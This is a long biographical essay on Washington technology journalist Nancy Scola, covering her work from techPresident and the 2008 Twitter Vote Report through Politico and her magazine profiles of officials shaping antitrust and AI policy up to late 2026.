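# Nancy Scola: Journalist of Technology and Politics

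## From congressional aide to techPresident

Nancy Scola is a journalist in Washington, D.C., who has covered technology and politics since the late 2000s, first for small online outlets, then for The Washington Post and Politico, and since 2021 as a freelance magazine writer. Much of her reporting has been about the people in government who decide what to do about new technology, which in recent years has meant AI.

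Scola studied anthropology and worked in Democratic politics before becoming a journalist. HuffPost's undated biography, *Nancy Scola*, gives the fullest account of her early career. It lists a bachelor's degree in anthropology from George Washington University and a master's in the subject from Boston University. Her master's thesis grew out of an undergraduate trip to the Kenyan island of Lamu and examined the legacy of the nineteenth-century slave trade on the Swahili coast. Her first job in Washington was at Social Compact, a non-profit that maps city neighbourhoods to show businesses where they might invest.

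In 2001 Scola joined the staff of the House Committee on Government Reform, where she worked under Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. Talking Biz News lists her as a professional staff member working on technology issues. Her HuffPost biography gives the year she left as "3005", presumably a typo for 2005. She then worked for Mark Warner of Virginia, now a senator, while he considered running for president in 2008. She handled his technology and innovation policy and maintained his contacts in the technology world. She also blogged at MyDD, a Democratic site, and was briefly chief online editor of Air America, the liberal radio network.

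This background is partisan, which is useful to know when reading her interviews with Republicans, and she was open about it. While guest-blogging for a week at The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, Scola (2009) told readers she had worked on "the hands-on side of politics" before "coming to my senses". Part of that work, she wrote, was helping a man figure out whether he wanted to be president, and he did not. As a writer, she hoped to guide people to the places where very geeky subjects, such as telecom policy and the food safety system, meet the wider culture.

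### Personal Democracy Forum and its question

By then Scola had a regular job at techPresident, a site and daily newsletter on how technology changes campaigns, government and civic life. Its publisher was Personal Democracy Forum, which also ran a conference in New York every year from 2004 to 2019. Andrew Rasiej, a technology entrepreneur, and Micah Sifry, a former editor at The Nation, founded and ran the organisation. According to its own history, the conference's sponsors included Microsoft, Google and Facebook. Scola wrote about Google and Facebook in these years, both for techPresident and for other publications. The parent company later changed its name to Personal Democracy Media.

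Sifry described techPresident's founding in Nieman Reports' *Cameras, Action and Accountability*, an essay from shortly before the 2008 election. At a technology conference in San Diego in early 2004, he noticed that about half of the 400 people in the audience were on their laptops, typing to each other in a chat room that the organisers had put up on a big screen behind the speakers. He thought the audience had turned a top-down event into something else, and he wondered whether the same could happen to politics. In December 2006 an email arrived about a student group for Barack Obama that had gathered 24,000 members online. Sifry and Rasiej decided that the internet would matter far more in 2008 than it had in 2004, and they started techPresident to follow it.

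The site covered how the candidates were using the web and, as Sifry put it, "how the Web is using them", rather than who was ahead in the polls. Its contributors were campaign veterans from both parties, who had to disclose any campaign ties and could not use the site to campaign for a candidate. Former online directors for the Republican National Committee praised Obama's web tactics there, and Howard Dean's former head of online organising praised Mike Huckabee's. The site also charted how many friends each candidate had on Facebook and MySpace. It won a Knight-Batten Award for innovation in journalism in 2007, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Micah Sifry*.

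Sifry believed that the internet was opening politics up. He wrote that top-down campaigning was finished and that the people who used to run it had "now lost control". So Scola joined a publication that kept its distance from the candidates but was much less detached about the technology.

Her link with the organisation went back to 2007, when she co-directed its unConference, a meeting whose participants set the agenda themselves. Later biographies list three different titles for her at techPresident, and only "associate editor" is dated. In October 2009 she wrote that she had been there for a year and a half, so she started in about the spring of 2008, and she held the title by that November's election. When The Washington Post hired her in May 2014, its editors described her as techPresident's "lead writer and associate editor" in a staff memo, which Roush (2014) reproduced in *WaPo hires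 new tech reporter*. A conference biography from her Politico years, Personal Democracy Forum's *Nancy Scola*, lists her as editor of the daily newsletter. All three titles most likely describe one job, since the associate editor of a small site might well write most of it and send out the newsletter too.

It is unclear exactly when Scola left techPresident. In January 2012, WNYC's *Nancy Scola*, a log of her appearances on New York public radio, described her only as a "politics and technology writer", and by that summer she was writing for The Atlantic. The site continued after she left, and Benton (2015), in *techPresident is being rebooted as Civicist*, reported its relaunch as Civicist in May 2015.

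### Twitter Vote Report

Scola's best-documented work from 2008 was organising an effort to protect voters through Twitter, then a young service for posts of up to 140 characters. The American Prospect (2008) reported that she got the idea from watching a Twitter user called notq during that year's Republican convention. From a desktop computer in Tempe, Arizona, notq remotely coordinated protesters, press and legal aid. In a post published on 6 October, four weeks before the election, Scola and Allison Fine, a senior editor at Personal Democracy Forum, asked whether Twitter could be an antidote to voting problems.

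They argued that election protection had been left mostly to lawyers, who tend to arrive after the damage is done, while thousands of ordinary voters could spot a problem and help fix it the same day. "A lot of problems can be solved by people making noise," she told The Wall Street Journal, a remark the Foreign Policy Association also quoted.

Programmers read the post and volunteered. The main account of what followed is a field report by Keim and Clark (2009) for American University's Center for Social Media. Three of the volunteers, including Andy Carvin of National Public Radio (NPR), had already been building a similar system for hurricane reports and brought it with them. Scola and Fine sought institutions that could publicize the project, and soon recruited Common Cause, Rock the Vote, NPR, PBS and the coalition of voter-protection groups. Nearly 20 skilled volunteers built the system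 in under a month. Some employers covered their staff's time, as Personal Democracy Forum did for Scola, and a foundation paid $144.67 for the 13 domain names.

A voter sent in a report by adding tags to a short message:

- #votereport marked the message as part of the project, and a second tag gave the zip code.
- #machine meant a broken voting machine, and #wait:120 meant a queue of two hours.
- #EP followed by a state's two letters (#EPOH for Ohio) asked for legal help from the Election Protection coalition.

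Most voters weren't on Twitter, so the team added other ways to send reports. The Twitter Vote Report wiki page *What is twittervotereport?* lists text messages, an automated phone line and apps for iPhone and Android. Volunteers known as sweepers read the incoming messages and fixed mangled tags, and software put the reports on live maps and graphs of waiting times. The team also published the raw data as an open feed so that NPR stations and bloggers could show the parts relevant to them.

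The project drew 12,545 submissions from about 7,500 people. Some 131 million Americans voted, so there was roughly one report for every 10,000 voters, far too few to detect most problems. There was little large-scale trouble that day, and Keim and Clark concede that the election never fully tested the system and that its success lay mainly in showing that such a system could be built. A few serious reports reached the Election Protection coalition, including one of false ballots handed out to people queueing in Virginia. But most of the day's messages came from voters who were pleased to have voted, which surprised the organisers.

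The most important weakness was who took part. Few people in the poor and minority communities most at risk of voter suppression used Twitter, and Keim and Clark suspected that the press coverage circulated mainly among existing enthusiasts. Their report is frank about this, though Jessica Clark, its second author, had taken part herself as a sweeper on Election Day and had also written the American Prospect article.

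Ushahidi, a platform for crowdsourced crisis reporting, built the code into a new tool, which volunteers in India used to monitor the 2009 election there. They received fewer than 200 reports, and one of the core volunteers wrote midway through that they had so far failed. Carvin and others had more success with a version for Obama's inauguration, which collected more than 35,000 contributions.

### Broadband, petitions and Uber

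Scola's freelance writing in these years shifted from campaigns towards policy. In March 2010 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and internet services, released its National Broadband Plan. Congress had asked for the plan the year before, and according to the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Summary of FCC's National Broadband Plan* it had to include a strategy for affordable access. Scola picked up a copy at an FCC press briefing the day before the release and blogged about its 360 pages for the Prospect as she read them. Her author page, The American Prospect's *Nancy Scola*, still has the openings of those posts. One is titled "I Read the National Broadband Plan So That You Don't Have To". Another notes that land-based broadband had reached only about 10 percent on tribal lands, compared with an adoption rate of 50 percent among rural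 Americans.

Scola also argued that the plan did little to encourage competition among internet providers, while most advocates of wider access thought it was good but limited. A week later she thought others were starting to agree with her, though she allowed that this might be "wishful thinking". Competition remained central to her reporting in the form of antitrust, the law against monopoly and unfair restraint of competition, which has become a main tool in US efforts to curb the large technology companies.

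In July 2012, Scola interviewed Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman from California who had helped lead the opposition to the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill that would have made websites police their users for copyright infringement. In Nextgov's *Congressman Darrell Issa's call to the Internet's right side* (2012), a partial reprint from The Atlantic, she asked him about a new conservative vision for internet policy. He answered that government should do as little as possible online, and he counted net neutrality as overregulation. Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers must treat all lawful traffic alike. It bars them, for example, from slowing down some content or charging a fee for a "fast lane" (McSherry and Cianciolo, *Why You Should Worry About Losing Net Neutrality*, 2017).

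Scola raised an objection from Issa's own side rather than arguing the liberal case against him. He had co-written a Digital Bill of Rights with the Democratic senator Ron Wyden, and some conservatives called it "rights inflation". She asked what a right to equal access to the internet could mean except a government broadband policy. Issa replied that he meant an equal opportunity to get access, not a promise that anyone else would pay for it. Her question was better than a hostile one would have been, because he had to clarify a point that his document had left vague. People in policy circles read the interview too. The next day, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Why Conservatives Must Heed Congressman Issa's Call*.

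In March 2013, Nextgov ran Scola's *How Obama's Tech Tools are Changing the Debate* (2013), again from The Atlantic. It argues that the White House petition site and the administration's online video chats kept turning obscure technical questions into real policy issues, because the people who sign online petitions and the people who work on technology in government are both rather nerdy. The article opens with a petition to let consumers unlock their mobile phones so that they could take them to another network. The petition passed the 100,000 signatures that triggered an official reply, and ten days later the White House agreed with it. Two Politico writers had recently cast Obama as a puppet master who used such tools to get round the press, and Scola thought their account missed this effect on policy.

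The phone petition partly supports her argument, since it got the White House to respond on a subject that few political reporters were following. But an official statement of agreement doesn't change the law, and the Politico complaint was about accountability, which a president can still avoid while answering petitions. Her piece explains how issues reach the agenda better than it explains who holds power once they are there.

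The longest of these early pieces is a feature of more than 6,500 words on Uber for Next City, a magazine about urban affairs. Scola (2013) opens with her own first ride, a 14.35-mile trip before dawn in San Francisco that took 19 minutes and 43 seconds and cost $54.04. The ride won her over, and she asks what other broken systems she has been putting up with. Americans have hired cars with drivers for over a century, but the people who wrote the rules for it did not anticipate a company like Uber. Scola expected Uber either to remake the market or to be remade by it, and she chose Washington, D.C., as the best place to watch the fight. The Post's editors called the article "definitive" in their hiring memo, though they had a reason to praise the work of someone they were hiring.

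Scola's Uber piece dealt with a technology that arrived before the rules for it, a problem Washington would face again with AI. The piece is not evidence of her views on today's AI. She was writing about taxis, phone locks and broadband about nine years before ChatGPT, and her opinions on those subjects are clear when she has them. Her way of working does carry over. She reads the long document, finds an official or a local fight where an abstract question has become practical, and asks people about the weak point in their own position.

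## Daily technology reporting at the Washington Post and Politico

The Washington Post hired Scola in May 2014 for its financial desk, with a lead role on The Switch, the paper's technology policy blog. She started on 30 June. In the memo that Roush reproduced, her new editors credited her anthropology degrees with giving her "a high-altitude view" of how technology affects society. They also wanted "old-fashioned reporting and breaking news", whereas she had been writing long features.

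The date of her move to Politico is less clear. According to Next City's *Stories by Nancy Scola*, she became a technology reporter at Politico shortly after returning from Havana. She was still writing for the Post in late September 2014, and her byline had appeared in Politico by October 2017. Politico later promoted her to senior technology reporter. A biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, places that job at Politico Pro, Politico's subscription news service for people who work on policy. She still had the title on 3 February 2021, when Talking Biz News reported that she was leaving.

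### Net neutrality and the FCC's comment system

Scola joined the Post during a dispute over net neutrality. A court had thrown out the FCC's 2010 rules after Verizon challenged them, and the agency's chairman, Tom Wheeler, had proposed new ones. The main question was whether to allow deals for paid fast lanes. According to the Benton Institute's *August 2014* (2014), a collection of news digests, the proposal would tacitly allow such deals unless the FCC considered them "commercially unreasonable". Wheeler had said he would consider them unreasonable, but the proposed rule did not include his view. President Obama said in August that he didn't want some users to have better access to the internet than others, and Scola's colleague Brian Fung suspected that Obama was frustrated with the FCC.

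Activist groups such as Fight for the Future and Demand Progress wanted stronger rules. But 33 technology manufacturers and suppliers, including Cisco, IBM and Intel, wrote to the commerce secretary that regulating broadband like a public utility would be "extremely disruptive" and would discourage investment.

The activists' big event was Internet Slowdown Day on 10 September. In her preview, which survives as a digest in Benton Institute's *September 2014* (2014), Scola told readers that sites such as Vimeo, Etsy and reddit would show visitors a spinning loading icon but keep running at full speed. She explained that these companies had become essential to their users, so a real slowdown would anger their audiences and perhaps their shareholders. Their importance also let them put a political message in front of millions of people. Her preview shows that the protest, which looked like a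 grassroots campaign, relied on businesses with interests of their own.

Her article of 24 September 2014, "Inside the collapse of the FCC's digital infrastructure – and the rush to save it", is a good example of her policy reporting from this period. Before an agency like the FCC adopts a rule, it asks the public for comments, which become part of the official record. People filed them through an online system built long before mass internet campaigns. By 16 July, when Wheeler wrote about the problem on the FCC blog (2014), the agency had received more than 900,000 comments and extended its first deadline. By 4 August it had over 1.1 million. The FCC released the comments as 1.4 gigabytes of data, about two and a half times the plain text of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

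The second round of comments closed on 15 September. David Bray, the FCC's chief information officer, then published the official account, carried in Benton Institute's *September 19, 2014* (2014). He wrote that his team had "worked around the clock" and used workarounds to keep the aging system running. Scola's article came out a few days later. According to Benton Institute's *Inside the collapse of the FCC's digital infrastructure*, she reported that activists and FCC staff had worked together hour by hour to keep the system up, and that they sometimes irritated each other.

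Wheeler had already admitted in July, in a post titled "The Need to Modernize the FCC's IT Systems", that the equipment was old. Scola added that the agency was cooperating with the people campaigning to change its proposal, and explained why both wanted the system to work. The FCC needed to look competent enough to regulate modern technology, and the activists needed their supporters' comments to get through. Neither side would have had much reason to emphasize in a press release how much it depended on the other. Scola's account of friction between the two groups also suggests that she had sources in both, or at least people willing to describe what happened behind the scenes.

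Lauren Moxley later cited the article in the *Administrative Law Review* as evidence of the strain that the record number of comments had caused. The FCC announced 3.9 million comments, but the Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC Comment Process Also Apply to 2014* found only 2.1 million in the electronic record. The Sunlight Foundation, an open-government group, had already found a similar gap in the second round, where it counted 1.67 million documents and the FCC had reported 2.5 million. On 23 December 2014 Bray and Gigi Sohn, an adviser to Wheeler, published a post on the FCC blog titled "Setting the Record Straight on Open Internet Comments".

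The FCC adopted strong net neutrality rules in 2015. Two years later, under a new chairman, Ajit Pai, it proposed to overturn them. The ACLU opposed the change in *Comments of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2017), arguing that the rules protected each person's right to an uncensored internet. The commission voted for repeal on 14 December 2017. A commentary in the Benton Institute's *Network Neutrality* described the vote as a victory for the internet providers' lobbyists.

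By then the concern about the comment system had shifted from whether it could handle the volume, the subject of Scola's article, to whether the comments were real. Anonymous parties had filed fraudulent comments, according to E Pluribus Unum's *The FCC Should Avoid Regulatory CAPTCHA*. Pai told two senators that he had proposed rebuilding the system with safeguards against abuse. The Technology Policy Institute thought the 2014 process deserved much the same criticism. If so, the large number of comments that year was weaker evidence of public opinion than it seemed at the time.

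### Writing for people who work on policy

At Politico, Scola wrote for a narrower audience. In a company description reproduced by Sydney Business Insights, Politico promises journalism that is "more useful to people with a professional interest in public affairs". Politico Pro's subscribers are mainly lobbyists, congressional staff, officials and companies whose business depends on regulation. They pay to learn about a draft bill or an appointment early enough to act. A change of wording in a proposed rule might be a major story for them even if a general newspaper wouldn't cover it.

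The Office of American Innovation, which President Trump set up in March 2017 under his son-in-law Jared Kushner, illustrates the difference. The White House said the office would recommend ways to improve government services, working with career staff and "private-sector and other external thought leaders". Most newspaper readers would probably be more interested in Kushner than in the services. Someone who sells software to federal agencies would want to know which companies the White House was consulting, and whether the recommendations would affect the next round of contracts.

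Morning Tech, Politico's weekday newsletter on technology policy, serves many of the same people. One edition had the headline "Key Hill staffers to know on tech", which is useful mainly to readers who might need to call those staffers. It also covered Trump's threat to regulate online platforms for alleged bias against conservatives. NetChoice's *Politico Morning Tech*, published on the trade group's own website, reproduces the part of that item headed "Industry rebuttal". It quotes the president of NetChoice, which represents internet companies, saying that such regulation would violate the Constitution, and a tweet from TechFreedom, a libertarian group. A trade group could therefore read the newsletter, serve as a source for it and republish its coverage.

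One risk of this arrangement is that reporters who need a quick reaction will tend to call organisations that have a statement ready and leave out people without a lobbyist. But it also puts pressure on reporters to be accurate, because many readers know the subject well and will notice a mistake about a bill they helped to write.

It is unclear how much of Morning Tech was Scola's work. The NetChoice excerpt has no byline, and neither ITIF's biography nor the Talking Biz News notice mentions the newsletter. Her title links her more firmly to Politico Pro, which requires a subscription.

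### Campaigns and the platforms

Scola's best-known subject at Politico was the role of online platforms in political campaigns, which she had followed since techPresident. In 2008, techPresident had charted how many Facebook friends each candidate had. "How Facebook, Google and Twitter 'Embeds' Helped Trump in 2016", which she published in October 2017, examined the work that employees of these companies did alongside campaign staff.

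The article reported on *Technology Firms Shape Political Communication*, a study by Kreiss and McGregor (2017). They interviewed staff at Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and Google, along with digital and social media directors from the 2016 primary and general election campaigns, and spent time observing at the Democratic convention. They found that the companies' staff did much more than sell advertising, acting almost as consultants who helped shape a campaign's digital strategy and what it published.

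This is good evidence about what the embeds did, since it comes from people on both sides of the arrangement. It can't show how many votes the embeds moved, so "helped" doesn't mean that they won Trump the election. The study was also broader than the headline, which named only Trump. News editors understandably focused on the winner, but the practice mattered whoever won, because companies that Congress might want to regulate were giving close, practical help to the people running for office.

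The watchdog group Campaign for Accountability cited Scola's article alongside the study in *Partisan Programming* (2018). According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Derailing Democracy*, Facebook eventually said it would pull back from on-site support and offer campaign advice through a public website. Google apparently said nothing about its plans. The project found no explicit mention of embeds for the 2020 election, but found Facebook and Google employees who described advising campaigns in much the same way as before.

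Congress was turning against the large platforms during these years. Republicans complained of bias against conservatives, and members of both parties worried about the companies' market power. In July 2020 a House antitrust panel questioned the chief executives of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Congress was moving closer to a concern Scola had raised in 2010, when she complained that the National Broadband Plan did little for competition. The argument continued after she left Politico, and ITIF lists her for a July 2026 debate on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products. Two other people argued the opposing sides, so she was presumably the moderator.

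Scola seems to have reported little or nothing on AI before 2021. A biography from her Politico years, on Personal Democracy Forum's website, mentions campaign technology and net neutrality as examples of her subjects, and ITIF's biography describes her field only as technology, politics and public policy. She may have written an occasional AI story for Politico Pro's subscribers, but she was not known for it. She covered the agencies, committees and companies that would later have to deal with AI.

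### Leaving Politico

Scola planned to leave near the end of February 2021 but stay on as a contributing editor at Politico Magazine, the company's section for long features, profiles and essays. By then she had also taught digital journalism to master's students at Georgetown University. She often moderated panels on technology policy.

Scola's daily articles are useful for establishing what happened, when, and who wanted what, but much less so for finding out what she thought. In late August 2014, for example, she reported that Obama was nominating Danny Marti, a trademark and copyright lawyer, as the White House's coordinator of intellectual property enforcement. The job had been vacant for a year, and the top post at the patent office had also been empty for a long time. According to the version in Benton Institute's *August 29, 2014* (2014), the vacancies had led to "grumbling in some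 quarters" that the White House was neglecting the subject. A reader can't tell whether Scola agreed with the complaint.

She sometimes had more room for opinion at The Switch. Her preview of Internet Slowdown Day called the protest "a fascinating moment in the history of Internet activism", which is clearly her own view. But someone could agree with it and still think that the FCC should not regulate broadband.

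## Magazine profiles of the officials who make AI and technology policy

Since leaving Politico's staff in 2021, Scola has written long features as a freelancer. She is a contributing writer at Politico Magazine and writes for Washingtonian magazine. Her biography at the Knight First Amendment Institute also lists features in New York, Wired and The Information, a subscription site about the technology business.

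Several of these features profile people who shape technology policy. *The stakes for tech's future in '24* (Robertson, 2023), a Politico newsletter interview with Scola, gives two examples: Bruce Reed, then President Biden's deputy chief of staff, and Matt Stoller, an antitrust campaigner. Scola told Robertson she was "constantly amazed" at how much power staffers have when the public doesn't know their names. That is a good reason to profile such people, but their power is hard to see, and a writer can easily exaggerate it.

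### Lina Khan

In June 2021, Lina Khan became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. Scola (2021) profiled her that autumn for New York magazine in *30 Minutes With… Lina Khan*. Khan was 32 and teaching at Columbia Law School remotely from Texas when she learned that Biden wanted her as one of the commission's five members. After her confirmation hearing, she was "pretty startled" to hear that she would lead the agency, which had 1,100 employees and a $384 million budget.

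Scola called Khan "indisputably the most powerful figure in the anti-monopoly vanguard", a judgement that Khan's job supports. She was more careful with Khan's ideas, crediting her with giving "a clarifying voice" to the view that concentrated corporate power threatens Americans' freedoms as well as their finances. This praises how Khan puts the argument without committing Scola to it. The line under the headline playfully notes that Khan, who thinks corporations abuse their power, is "consolidating some clout of her own" to fight them. Khan held the post until January 2025, according to Columbia Law School's *Lina Khan*, and now teaches at the school again.

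### Bruce Reed and Biden's AI executive order

Reed's influence is harder to judge, because a deputy chief of staff runs no agency and has no legal powers of his own, so any claim about it depends on what happened in private. Politico Magazine published Scola's profile of him in November 2023, just after Biden signed an executive order setting federal policy on the risks of AI. The headline was "Biden's Elusive AI Whisperer Finally Goes On Record. Here's His Warning".

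Reed came to AI as a generalist. Results for America's *Bruce Reed* describes him as President Clinton's chief domestic policy adviser, who oversaw the 1994 crime bill and the 1996 welfare reform law. He was later Vice President Biden's chief of staff. In a podcast interview after he left the White House, Sidecar's *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*, he described how the government reacted to ChatGPT and argued that people don't need to be technology experts to lead responsibly on AI. The argument is fair, though it also supports his own qualifications for the work.

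An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it needs no vote in Congress. Biden's order covered harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and fraud, and ones that more capable systems might cause, such as help with biological weapons. It also required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

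"Whisperer" implies that the policy came from one adviser's influence over the president. A Politico article not by Scola, quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), explained the order differently. It called the order a "111-page laundry list of priorities" that both the technology industry and its critics had immediately supported. It suggested that the White House had made the order so vast to "paper over the growing tension" between rival factions on AI, some of them with real influence in the Democratic Party.

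If that is right, the order's length and breadth came more from bargaining than from Reed's personal views. Other staff had also been working on AI for some time. A former member of the White House technology policy team writes in The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats* that they helped write the AI Bill of Rights, a set of basic guardrails, and took part in negotiations on the first international agreement on AI. The White House published the AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, so at least some of the policy predated the alarm that ChatGPT caused.

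The two accounts can both be true. Someone had to get the factions and the agencies to accept one document and put it in front of the president, and deputy chiefs of staff do that kind of work. From the evidence, I think Reed got the order finished and many others supplied what was in it. When Robertson asked Scola who would be influential in a second Biden term, she named Reed first and then Senator Elizabeth Warren, who she said was "incredibly influential behind the scenes" on technology.

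When Reed moved to Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, his new employer used the magazine's description of him as a credential, announcing him as an "AI Whisperer", in quotation marks. The headline of the press release, Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025), also gave him a title he had never held. Editors usually write magazine headlines, so "AI Whisperer" may not have been Scola's phrase.

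### After the order

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Scola had told Robertson in 2023 that a second Trump administration would probably care more about how AI could benefit the United States than about "how we make sure this is safe for Americans".

In 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed AI safety as "hand-wringing" at a summit in Paris. By May 2026, "even the Trump White House" wanted AI tested before release, Reed (2026) pointed out in *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* Reed attributed the change to Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos, a model powerful enough to make the administration bring back advance review.

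Reed had a reason to tell the story this way, since he was using it to promote his new project. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, also report that the administration's approach now amounts to approving advanced models before release. Biden's order had only required companies to report on their tests. Trump's officials threw out that rule and ended up with a stricter practice, without Reed or anyone like him in the White House. This is probably the best evidence against explaining AI policy through a single adviser, since the models' capabilities seem to have influenced the White House more than any adviser did.

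Reed's new project is the Youth AI Safety Institute, which plans to "crash-test" chatbots and AI companions used by children. Its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, so it will presumably test its own backers' products. A link to a funder doesn't guarantee a good rating, since Common Sense Media has already rated Anthropic's Claude a "moderate risk" and ChatGPT-5 a "high risk".

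### Federal AI legislation in late 2026

A law would be harder to undo than an executive order, but Congress has not passed a general law on advanced AI. For much of 2026 the argument was about preemption, or federal law overriding state law. In March the White House asked Congress to override state AI safety laws. Common Sense Media, Reed's employer, objected in its *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), arguing that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further.

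In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. One safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Pressure on Congress to act on AI grew over the summer, after a series of incidents involving AI agents. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. One would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment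 on Capitol Hill*. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but warned that regulation might take a while.

That same week Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders. They wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. Common Sense Media signed, as did Common Cause, which had been a partner in Scola's Twitter Vote Report in 2008.

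By 4 December there were three serious bills, and Hashim and colleagues called two of them the strongest so far. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much else they demand:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
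- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a licensing scheme. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a reversal for Trahan, whose June draft would have. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But that requirement is also an executive action, so a later president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

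### Gail Slater

Scola wrote about Slater twice. In December 2024, after Trump chose Slater to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, Scola and Nick Wingfield wrote "Trump Chooses a 'Happy Warrior' as His Antitrust Cop" for The Information. The article opens about a decade earlier, when Slater was general counsel to a technology trade group and worked closely with Gigi Sohn, then head of the internet rights group Public Knowledge. That is an awkward past for someone right-wing populists expected to take on Big Tech. Slater had also been an antitrust lawyer at the FTC for ten years and had advised Vance when he was a senator, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Abigail Slater*.

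The Senate confirmed Slater by 78 votes to 19 in March 2025, and Scola's longer profile of her appeared in Politico Magazine that May. Raw Story's *'Next great hope'* quotes it at some length. Slater had told senators that with so few large platforms, "someone can be disappeared from the Internet quite easily". Her deputy, Roger Alford, called censorship "the downstream manifestation of monopoly power". On this argument, a company can silence a speaker when there are no good alternatives, so breaking its market power also limits its power over speech. The argument combines a conservative complaint, that platforms silence people on the right, with a remedy many Democrats also wanted.

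The argument persuaded at least one Democrat. Luther Lowe, a former Yelp official who had long urged regulators to act against Google, said he "could not be happier" with the appointment. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, described an "uneasy coalition" of left and right, and Khan said Slater was "key to that".

The obvious worry was that Trump would use antitrust cases to punish companies he disliked. Alford replied that defendants had alleged political enforcement under recent presidents of both parties and "lost each time they brought those allegations to court". His answer doesn't address cases that the government drops because a company has friends in the White House, and those turned out to be the bigger problem for Slater.

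Ahmari (2025), who had profiled her for UnHerd a month earlier, was more pessimistic about the coalition. He thought the populists around Trump had got their tariffs and immigration crackdown, but that the administration's contradictions on monopoly could leave them looking like "utter saps". By November the wider alliance was breaking up. Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* (2025) reported that Khan was helping to run New York mayor-elect Zohran Mamdani's transition, while Bannon was demanding an investigation into whether Mamdani was in the country legally.

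The administration forced Slater out in February 2026. ABA Journal's *Justice Department's head of antitrust resigns amid tensions on enforcement* cites people familiar with her office who said she had clashed with the department's leaders over how aggressively to enforce the law. Bloomberg Government's *'Good Riddance'* describes how her superiors often took key decisions away from her, while Republicans close to Trump acted as go-betweens for companies that wanted to merge. Hoffman (2026), in *After DOJ antitrust firing, Trump's Washington is wide open for mergers*, concluded that the White House's business-friendly side had beaten Slater, Vance and Bannon.

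In 2023 Scola told Robertson that Trump shared many of Biden's impulses on antitrust. She also said companies couldn't tell whom Trump would listen to, a point that has held up better than the first.

### Access and influence

A profile is good at showing how an official thinks. Slater's argument about censorship and monopoly would be hard to find in a court filing, and it explains why a conservative lawyer would want to continue lawsuits she had inherited from Biden's officials. But the writer usually needs the official's cooperation, and officials tend to cooperate when it suits them. The White House had good reason to want its AI order explained in November 2023, just after Biden signed it. Politico's headline also advertised the magazine's access to Reed, whom it called "elusive".

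It is also difficult to judge an official's influence from a profile. Slater's superiors overruled her even though she had the formal authority that Reed lacked. A sitting official is unlikely to admit that to a magazine. Bloomberg Government learned of it from people close to the agency and published the story as she was leaving. Scola profiled both Khan and Slater early in their tenures, and such profiles are better evidence of what officials hoped to do than of what they could get done.

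Profiles of officials can also miss the people affected by the technology. In Washingtonian's *We Must Regulate AI, a Tech-Policy Expert Says* (2026), an interview by Andrew Beaujon, not Scola, the civil-rights advocate Alexandra Reeve Givens described an automated tool for screening job candidates. Testers did the whole job interview in a foreign language and still scored 80 percent, because the software was judging their tone of voice and apparent attitude. Givens said tools like this already help decide who gets jobs, loans and public benefits, and "nobody's talking about it". A profile of a White House adviser would cover these tools only if the adviser or the reporter brought them up.

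Some of Scola's recent features do not focus on a powerful person. In *Inside Washington's Controversial Addiction to Autopens*, written for Washingtonian, Scola (2025) looked at how the White House and Congress came to rely on machines that copy people's signatures. Her newest article, "Ideological Fluoride" in Columbia Journalism Review, is about a health news site's attempt to cover trust in science. Neither is about AI, but she could also ask how officials came to rely on AI, as she did with autopens.

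## What Scola has said in her own voice

Scola gives her opinions most directly in a question-and-answer profile for TheBridge, a networking group for people in technology, policy and politics. The profile is undated but probably from early 2021, because she had left Politico, was launching Slow Build and mentioned a mountain hike "this winter".

When TheBridge asked what an earlier job had taught her, Scola chose her five years on Capitol Hill. She said that problems that look easy usually get much harder once solving them is your job. Her rule for reporting is therefore to "keep digging" when a source insists that the answer to a perplexing problem is obvious. She did this in her 2012 interview with Darrell Issa, when she pressed him on what a right to equal access would require.

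TheBridge also asked what innovators could learn from policymakers. Scola answered that policymakers think first about who a policy will affect, if only because journalists will "holler at them about it" if they don't. She said innovators often "bolt-on" this thinking after finishing the product. She thought they now accepted in principle that this was bad practice but kept building things the same way.

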